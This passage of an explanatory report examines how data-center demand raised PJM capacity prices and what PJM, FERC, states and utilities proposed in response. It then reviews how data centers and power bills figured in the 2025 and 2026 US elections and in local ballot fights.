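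Joseph Bowring, the head of PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep the pledge in PJM under its current rules. A company can pay for its own plant, substation and power lines, but PJM still adds its data center to the demand forecast for the regular capacity auction. If the new plant opens after the data center, or PJM has not yet counted it, the price rises for everyone. PJM held its latest auction four months after the companies signed, and the monitor attributes $6.3 billion of its cost to data centers. Some of those data centers may belong to companies that did not sign.

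### The backstop auction

In January 2026 the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states called for new PJM market rules, and the administration asked for an emergency "backstop" power auction, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). The emergency auction would guarantee a price for up to 15 years to new power plants, batteries and other supply, while PJM's regular auction guarantees a price for only one year.

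PJM changed the target several times. In April it proposed about 14.9 GW, Utility Dive reported. In May its board decided to buy only enough to cover the shortfall from the next regular auction, and that shortfall turned out to be 6.8 GW.

The plan with the most support among PJM's members would have let utilities and other suppliers, and possibly data centers, choose how much capacity to request. The board rejected it because a voluntary system might not secure enough capacity, according to PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026).

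Under PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), each winner would receive the price it asked for, but the average could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day. A plant with 500 MW of rated capacity that won at $500 would also have to sell its capacity in the regular auction, which pays $325. The backstop would then pay the remaining $175, or about $32 million a year.

If PJM bought the full 6.8 GW at an average of $555 while the regular price stayed at $325, the extra payments would total $574 million a year. Spread over all the power sold in PJM, that is about 63 cents a month for a household using 900 kWh. If the regular price fell to $175, the household's share would rise to about $1.04 a month. By the monitor's figures, data centers add much more than either amount, $7 a month, to the household's capacity cost for 2028/29. The backstop charge would not recover that $7, because data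 centers would stay in the regular auction.

The auction is meant to fill a shortage in the year starting June 2028, but it might do little for that shortage because new supply would have until June 2032 to open. PJM would rank projects by earliest starting year, then by lowest price. All the contracts would end in May 2043, so a plant that opens in June 2032 would get 11 years of payments instead of 15. A late plant would owe a penalty of 20% of its contract price, and PJM would cancel the contract after three years of delay.

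### Who would pay for the backstop

Under its original plan, PJM would have charged each utility's area according to its expected growth in demand between 2026 and 2028. The utility would then have assigned the cost to the companies that supply its customers. If it had not, PJM would have charged everyone in the area, including households. An area with 20% of the growth but 10% of the region's electricity use would have paid twice the average per kWh, or about $1.25 a month for a household using 900 kWh.

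PJM can charge suppliers, but states decide how suppliers and utilities divide the cost among retail customers. PJM therefore said the success of its backstop auction plan depended on states protecting those customers, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. PJM admitted that it was unclear which customers would pay in states that had no rules for this.

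State consumer advocates objected to an early version of the plan in March. In the Joint Consumer Advocates' *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Comments*, they warned that existing customers could pay for plants built for data centers. Customers could also pay for unneeded plants if PJM bought too much. A 15-year contract increases that risk, because customers keep paying even if the data centers never open.

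PJM filed its plan with FERC on July 31 and intended to take bids from September 30 to October 21. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months. FERC wanted to examine how PJM would divide the cost, what collateral suppliers would post and what a utility would owe if it left PJM. It also encouraged PJM to file a better version instead of waiting. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that PJM then postponed the auction and that FERC's chair criticized the "mess".

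PJM filed an amended reliability backstop proposal on October 29. PJM would take bids from March 1 to 28, 2027, set the final target on April 28 and announce the results on May 10, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). It would now divide the cost according to growth in large loads alone, measured from actual demand in summer 2026. Areas where other demand is growing would no longer pay for that growth, but states would still decide how much of the charge reaches households.

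The auction may be very small. PJM will recalculate the shortfall, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the target could drop from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities have cut their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If lower forecasts account for all of that drop, they have removed about 6.6 GW of expected peak demand, or 40% of the data center load that PJM added to its forecast for the July auction.

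The lower forecast would not have reduced the price customers owe from the July auction. With a shortfall of 630 MW, PJM's demand curve would still have given an uncapped price of nearly $500, above the $325 cap. The lower forecast does make overbuying a more serious problem, because PJM might have signed 15-year contracts for the full 6.8 GW if the auction had taken place on time.

PJM is also trying to match data centers with new power plants so they can sign contracts directly with each other. It asked for proposals in June and expected the matching to take six to nine months. Any new supply that data centers contract for would reduce the amount PJM buys in the backstop auction.

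### Could new plants push out old ones?

The research firm Aurora Energy has objected that new supply could push out old plants. Winners of the backstop auction must offer their capacity in the regular auction at a price of zero, so PJM would buy it before almost anything else. If this lowered the regular price enough, some old plants would close. PJM could therefore pay $555 for a new megawatt and lose an old one that would have stayed open for much less.

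This is unlikely while PJM is short of capacity. Based on the demand curve for the July auction, the price would have stayed at the cap unless supply had been about 8 GW larger. Earlier in the year, Jefferies thought even another 10 GW would leave the price at the cap, Utility Dive reported. But if the shortfall is now only 630 MW, about 2 GW of extra supply could start to lower the price. A small price drop would still help customers without closing many plants. The price floor of about $175 also protects most old plants through May 2030, though the backstop contracts last much longer.

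### Separate auctions and bringing your own power

The monitor wants data centers to arrange their own generation. PJM would hold separate auctions for those that can't and buy capacity for them under 15-year contracts. The forecast for the regular auction would no longer include data centers, so they could not raise its price, and other customers would not pay for capacity meant for data centers that never open.

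This could have saved other customers roughly $4 billion for 2028/29, the amount data centers will add to their capacity costs if all the expected ones open.

Data centers could probably afford the higher price. A 1 GW data center raises PJM's need for rated capacity by about 0.94 GW, which costs $111 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day and $190 million at $555. The extra $79 million a year is small compared with the roughly $30 billion that Maryland's consumer advocate estimates such a data center costs to build. Bowring argues that separate auctions would also benefit the technology companies by giving them a reliable supply.

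The power would have to come from new plants. If a data center signs a contract with an existing 1 GW nuclear plant, the region gains 1 GW of demand and no supply. Other customers then have to replace the plant's power, even though the data center appears to have brought its own.

Separate auctions would leave some costs in place. A data center's new gas plant would still burn gas and compete for scarce turbines, and the data center may still overload power lines. Existing data centers also raise capacity prices, and PJM would have to decide whether to remove them from the regular auction too. New plants take years to build, so someone must decide whether new data centers can connect before their supply is ready.

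PJM's market monitor proposed a queue that would make large customers wait to connect until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them. PJM's board chose other measures, and FERC denied a complaint the monitor filed in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*.

Vertically integrated utilities can separate the costs more easily. The parent company of NIPSCO, an Indiana utility, formed a second company to supply large customers while protecting NIPSCO's other customers. FERC authorized the power contracts between NIPSCO and the new company on November 19, 2026. Keeping the new power plants in a separate company should make it harder to add their cost to household rates, though the result depends on the contracts.

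### Flexible demand

Data centers would need less new capacity if they used less grid power in the few hours a year when supply is short. They can do this by running on batteries or backup generators, or by delaying work such as training an AI model. In the earlier example, 3 GW of data centers raised the capacity price from $83 to $254. If all 3 GW had agreed to stop drawing power during shortages, and PJM had left them out of its capacity requirement, the price would have stayed at $83.

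Flexible data centers, which cut their power use during shortages, can still raise energy prices during the rest of the year. They may also need new power lines if they draw heavily on the local grid at those other times.

PJM proposed to require flexibility from some data centers. It would have cut off large customers during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected this part of the plan on October 9, 2026, because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC did accept a registry of large loads, which requires utilities to give PJM better information for its forecasts.

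FERC has been more open to flexible service for data centers built next to power plants. Under PJM's old rules, a data center using 500 MW beside a plant producing 500 MW could appear to draw no power from the grid, although it would rely on the grid if the plant broke down. FERC found these rules let large customers shift costs to others, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026).

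FERC told PJM to offer these data centers new types of service. One lets them reserve a fixed amount of reliable grid power. Another is cheaper because PJM can interrupt it. Customers with interruptible service pay no capacity charge, and PJM does not have to buy capacity for them, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. At the current capped price, avoiding the charge would save a 1 GW data center about $111 million a year. Customers who reserve reliable power must do so for at least a year, to stop them from switching back and forth to avoid charges. FERC had approved part of the new system by July 2026 but asked for more changes.

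### Paying for transmission

Flexible service and separate auctions do not determine who pays for new high-voltage lines. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC ordered regional grid operators in June 2026 to fix their rules on data centers, but stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states complained that the order for PJM failed to address how to divide the cost of network upgrades.

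Even when a data center pays for its own connection to the grid, households may still help pay for lines many miles away that the grid operator must strengthen to serve it.

In November, PJM proposed to study new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer cost information (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint review could show sooner which upgrades each plant or data center needs, but someone must still decide who pays for them.

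### Price caps

The price cap has protected PJM's customers more than any of these measures so far. Its estimated savings total about $26 billion over three auctions, including $13.3 billion for 2028/29. A household using 900 kWh a month would save about $15 a month that year if its supplier passed on the full saving.

Data centers benefit from the cap too. If they make up 13% of peak demand in 2028/29, as PJM expects, they will save about $1.7 billion of the $13.3 billion. The cap limits how much they can raise other people's bills, but it does not make them pay a larger share of the cost.

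FERC approved a two-year extension of the cap and floor on April 28, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). PJM argued that high prices could do little to bring new plants quickly because companies were building them so slowly, and that capped prices would still encourage existing plants to stay open. Rosner voted for the extension but warned that it would "only make the situation in PJM more challenging" without changes to PJM's rules and to state permitting and procurement.

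The cap makes new plants less profitable. One with 500 MW of rated capacity earns about $59 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day, compared with $101 million at $555. Investors who expect further extensions have less reason to build even plants that would open after the current cap ends. But because prices are guaranteed for only one year at a time, removing the cap might raise bills for years before it added much supply.

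The backstop auction is partly a way around this problem. Paying $555 per megawatt-day for 6.8 GW of new capacity would cost about $1.4 billion a year, while removing the cap for all plants would have added $13.3 billion to the cost of the July auction. But investors may stop building for the regular market and wait for the next special auction.

The current cap ends with the 2029/30 capacity year. Unless FERC extends it again, the auction planned for May 2027 will be the first without it since the auction for 2025/26.

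## How have voters, politicians and the industry reacted?

Public opinion turned sharply against data centers in 2026, and in November Democrats who had promised to restrict them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Rising power bills were a campaign issue almost everywhere, but there is little evidence that they decided many races. In polls, more people blame utilities than data centers for the rising bills.

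### Whom people blame

Pew Research Center asked 1,753 adults in March 2026 how their home energy costs had changed over the last few years. Three-quarters said their costs had gone up, including 42% who said they had gone up a lot (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills*). Pew then asked the people whose costs had risen to rate six possible reasons.

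| Possible reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility companies wanting to make more money | 64% | 21% | 10% |
| Data centers using more energy | 43% | 23% | 26% |
| Updating or expanding the grid | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Government regulations | 35% | 26% | 24% |
| Extreme weather | 27% | 37% | 13% |
| Using more energy at home | 13% | 34% | 6% |

About 48% of all adults said utilities' desire for more money was a major reason for higher energy bills, and about 32% said data centers were. The question covered heating fuel as well as electricity and did not list natural gas prices or general inflation as possible reasons. These answers do not match the measured causes well. Inflation accounts for most of the rise in power prices since 2019, utilities' allowed profit rates have barely changed, and the evidence that data centers raised prices is strong only in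 the PJM region.

Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to blame utilities and data centers. Republicans were more likely to call regulations a major reason (42%, against 29% of Democrats), and Democrats were more likely to call extreme weather one (35%, against 18% of Republicans).

The share of people who blame data centers depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In another March poll, of 2,569 registered voters, only 15% blamed AI data centers for rising electricity costs, while 27% blamed general inflation and 22% said companies were using data centers as an excuse to raise profits. The Center Square (2026), the news service that commissioned the poll, added the 15% and the 22% and reported that 37% blamed data centers, although the 22% were blaming the companies.

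Polls with very different sponsors also find that many voters blame utilities. *The New Politics of Power* (2026), by Cygnal, a polling firm that works for Republicans, found that 38% of 1,500 likely voters blamed utilities first. *Utility Bills, Clean Energy, & Electoral Opportunity in 2026* (2026), by Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, found that 75% of voters blamed utilities and 79% blamed state regulators for letting utilities charge too much. Its wording on utilities, about companies "overcharging customers to increase profits", probably encouraged people to agree.

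Rising bills are one reason people object to data centers, but may not be the main one. Americans for Clean Energy Grid's *What breaks through on transmission* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 7,000 voters in which two-thirds gave rising bills as a reason to oppose data centers, although few of the opponents lived near one. The Harvard Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a poll in which people cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about electricity prices. Both findings can be true, because people can object to higher bills and still care more about their community.

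### The elections of November 2025

In November 2025, in the first statewide tests of the issue, Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia and ousted two Republicans from Georgia's Public Service Commission, the elected body that sets Georgia Power's rates. Electricity costs were a key issue in all three states, according to *Voter Anger At High Electric Bills And Data Centers*, a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill had promised to freeze utility rates, months after household bills there jumped by around a fifth.

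Voters in New Jersey and Virginia named economic concerns in general as their top issue. Goldman (2025) noted in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, the day after the vote, that no exit poll had yet shown that data centers influenced votes. Georgia's result is more suggestive, because the commission's main job is setting utility rates.

### The 2026 midterms

By the following summer, candidates of both parties were campaigning against data centers. In Wyoming, Republican Chuck Gray won a US House primary after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Michigan, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called for state and federal moratoriums days before he won his party's Senate primary.

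In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, attacked his opponent as "data center David Crowley". Crowley had opposed a moratorium, but under this pressure he supported one, as well as ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and he won.

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Much of the Democratic advertising tied Republicans to the industry through tax breaks, campaign donations or shares they were said to own.

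Democrats took control of Congress and won five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada (Pantazi, 2026, *In 5 states, Republicans may lose every statewide executive race*). Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races the AP had called by November 6, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centers or restrictions on them, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy.

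Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, made the most far-reaching campaign promise, a complete pause on new projects. The data firm Cleanview estimated that a pause could affect up to 88.4 GW of planned data centers, depending on how she carries it out, according to Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026). The study of announced Texas projects found that less than half that load would add $16.40 a month to the bill of a household using 1,000 kWh. Companies would never have built many of the planned data centers anyway, so a pause would avoid only part of any such increase.

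OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that Amy Acton won in Ohio after proposing a "conditional moratorium" and telling voters that they could not trust her opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, to protect them from "his fellow big-tech billionaires". A moratorium in Ohio would have little effect on the state's bills in the next two years, because PJM has already set capacity prices through May 2029. After that, data centers in other PJM states could still raise Ohio's bills.

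### Georgia's new majority

The election with the most direct effect on power bills was again in Georgia. Peter Hubbard kept the Public Service Commission seat he had won in 2025 and Shelia Edwards won an open seat, which gave Democrats a 3–2 majority. It was their first majority in more than 20 years, according to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026).

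*Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026) reported that Hubbard plans an "affordability docket", a series of hearings on why energy prices are high and how customers could save money. The new majority also wants to examine Georgia Power's rate requests more closely. Hubbard warned that any change would take time to reach bills. The company's base rates are frozen until mid-2028, so the commission's biggest decision may be what to do when the freeze ends.

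One of the majority's first disputes may be over a contract Georgia Power announced in August for an OpenAI data center in Savannah that needs 3,200 MW. The company says the deal will cut the typical customer's bill by $15 a month. It blacked out the prices and construction costs in the published contract, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Saving a million households $15 a month takes $180 million a year. If the data center's demand averages 85% of 3,200 MW, it will buy about 24 billion kWh a year. For every million households that get the saving, it must therefore pay about 0.75 cents per kWh more than it costs to serve. Georgia Power has more than two million household customers, so the claim requires a margin of at least 1.5 cents per kWh. That is possible, but it is a lot for a customer that could have chosen another state.

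### Did power bills move votes?

Polls differ widely on how much data centers mattered to voters in November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in the network's exit polls called them a major factor in their vote. In an October NBC News poll, only 3% called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. The questions differ enough to explain the gap, since a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue.

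The CBS exit polls also found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. CBS concluded that this opposition helped Democratic candidates. But most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Many of the people who voted for Democrats would presumably have done so anyway.

Climate Power published another exit poll, by Hart Research, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage over Republicans on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Such a lead shows which party people trust on an issue, but not whether the issue changed their vote.

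However, Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, according to Christian Britschgi's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Campaigns also buy the most ads where they expect a close race, which would make the ads look less effective than they were. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

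Britschgi still thinks data centers mattered, because voters' main worry about them is the price of electricity, and the cost of living was the top concern in the NBC poll. This overlap makes the separate effect of data centers almost impossible to measure. Three-quarters of voters described the economy as not good or poor, according to ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026), and gasoline prices had risen far more than power prices.

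Even Georgia's results are weak evidence this time that power bills swayed voters. Democrats won every statewide office on the ballot there, including school superintendent, so they would probably have won the commission seats regardless of power bills. Georgia Power's typical household bill had also fallen by about $4 a month in June.

Heatmap's Jael Holzman concluded that data centers probably did not change many votes, although the election was "horrible" for the industry. That seems the best reading of the evidence. Data centers can still affect policy, because the winners made specific promises about them.

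### Where the parties stand

President Trump has defended data centers while most politicians have distanced themselves from them. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one, because the jobs and tax payments are "enormous" (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). In his State of the Union address, he promised that technology companies would generate the power they need and that the public would pay less for theirs (Fortune, 2026). The White House pledge followed in March.

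The Trump administration partly blames the closure of old power plants and has ordered some coal plants to stay open. Conservative groups such as the Institute for Energy Research put more of the blame on state renewable energy mandates. Some evidence supports each explanation in particular regions, but keeping old plants open also costs money.

Republicans in Congress have had more trouble settling on a position. They tend to present AI as a race with China that the United States must win, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. But their Senate campaign committee wrote a letter blaming the technology industry for its own unpopularity and saying that campaigns could not fix "the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy".

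Some conservatives want the Republican Party to go further. The Blaze's *Republicans must reject Big Tech land grabs or start losing elections* argues for this using the example of Festus, Missouri, a solidly conservative town that voted out four Republican councilmen who had approved rezoning for a $6 billion data center.

Democrats in Congress and Democratic candidates have led the push to regulate data centers or ban new ones, and many blame utilities as well as technology companies. Adam Hamilton, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in Kansas, wants competitive bidding for transmission projects in place of what he calls "lucrative contracts" for utilities. Heatmap's *The Anti-Utility Election* (2026) cites such proposals to argue that utilities were among the election's biggest losers. Investors seemed to disagree, as an index of utility shares fell by less than 1% on November 5, when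 the S&P 500 lost almost 4.4%.

Bidding could lower the cost of new lines, but transmission is one of the smaller parts of a power bill.

### The governors in PJM's region

Governors in the PJM region have focused on PJM itself, an issue on which the parties have mostly agreed. In September 2025, governors from both parties formed the PJM Governors' Collaborative to gain more say in how PJM is run. In January 2026, all 13 governors joined the Trump administration in calling for new market rules.

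Republican and Democratic governors agree on this partly because blaming the grid operator suits them both. They can't set PJM's capacity price but still have to answer to voters for the bills. Their pressure has also produced results, most of all the price cap that Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro negotiated.

Governors have to weigh keeping bills down against attracting investment. By late August, governors of both parties had begun to toughen their rules, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). A governor who turns a data center away gives up the tax revenue and jobs it would bring, while much of the benefit of lower capacity prices goes to households in the other PJM states.

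### Local opposition

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or stricter zoning. Opponents of data centers won all but two, according to Reason. These votes are better evidence of public feeling than the races for governor, because each was only about data centers. They do not show that people were voting on power bills, since noise, water and farmland are often the main complaints and a local ban hardly changes the price of power.

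Opponents of data centers had also won earlier local contests. *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026) reported that a Wisconsin city voted in April to add new hurdles for data centers. Voters in Stokes County, North Carolina, removed two county commissioners days after they had backed a large project near a river, according to Heatmap. In Prince William County, Virginia, the fight over a proposed 2,000-acre development had led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats by the end of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

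Opposition was also growing in places with no project on the ballot. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* cites an April poll in Ohio in which 55% opposed a data center near them and 27% favored one. In Maine, 72% of voters opposed building data centers.

Some campaigns directly address power bills. An Indiana group wants state lawmakers to stop new data centers and redesign electricity rates to protect households, and organizations on the left and right have invited its leader to speak, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Unifying Issue*.

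In July 2026 the ratings firm Morningstar DBRS warned that local opposition could weaken the credit of data center projects. Opponents can make a project unprofitable by delaying it, even if they never win a ban. For example, a developer who has borrowed $1 billion at 7% owes $70 million in interest for every year that a lawsuit or zoning dispute keeps the building from opening, and collects no rent in the meantime.

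A town that blocks a data center can also cost other customers money if they are left paying for lines or capacity meant for it.

### The industry's replies

The industry's main argument is economic. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told the AP that he expected the winners to try to keep their promises, but that moratoriums would have "real world consequences". Communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026, so a host community can have a lot of money at stake.

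The argument is weaker as an answer to complaints about bills, because the county that hosts a data center collects the taxes, while households hundreds of miles away on the same grid help pay the higher capacity price. The present system doesn't send those households any of the taxes.

Technology companies have also begun to ask for regulation. Two days after the election, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and called for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Such rules might suit a large developer better than varying local bans, and they would also bind its competitors.

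Utilities say data centers already pay their way. Harry Sideris, the head of Duke Energy, told investors in February that data centers were "paying their fair share" where his company operates. Duke's utilities in the Carolinas and Florida own most of their power plants, so the claim is more plausible there than in New Jersey. Whether it is true still depends on how regulators divide the costs.

### Rival plans

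Research and advocacy groups mostly propose remedies that fit causes they already support. The Institute for Energy Research wants states to drop renewable energy mandates, while NRDC wants data centers to use less power at peak times. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid wants more high-voltage lines, but will have trouble persuading households to pay for them. In Cygnal's poll, 53% of likely voters said a grid fee of $5 to $10 would be a strain.

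Unlike the other proposals, the Climate and Community Institute's $20 billion plan to pay off overdue power bills would help people regardless of what caused their debts, but it would not lower their future bills. Ending mandates would do little in states that have none, and flexible data centers would help most in PJM, where capacity is scarce.

*Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), from the centrist research institute Brookings, warned in August that defeats for candidates who favored data centers could lead to more moratoriums, which could threaten AI investment and stock market gains. Many of those candidates have since lost, but most of the winning governors do not take office until January 2027.
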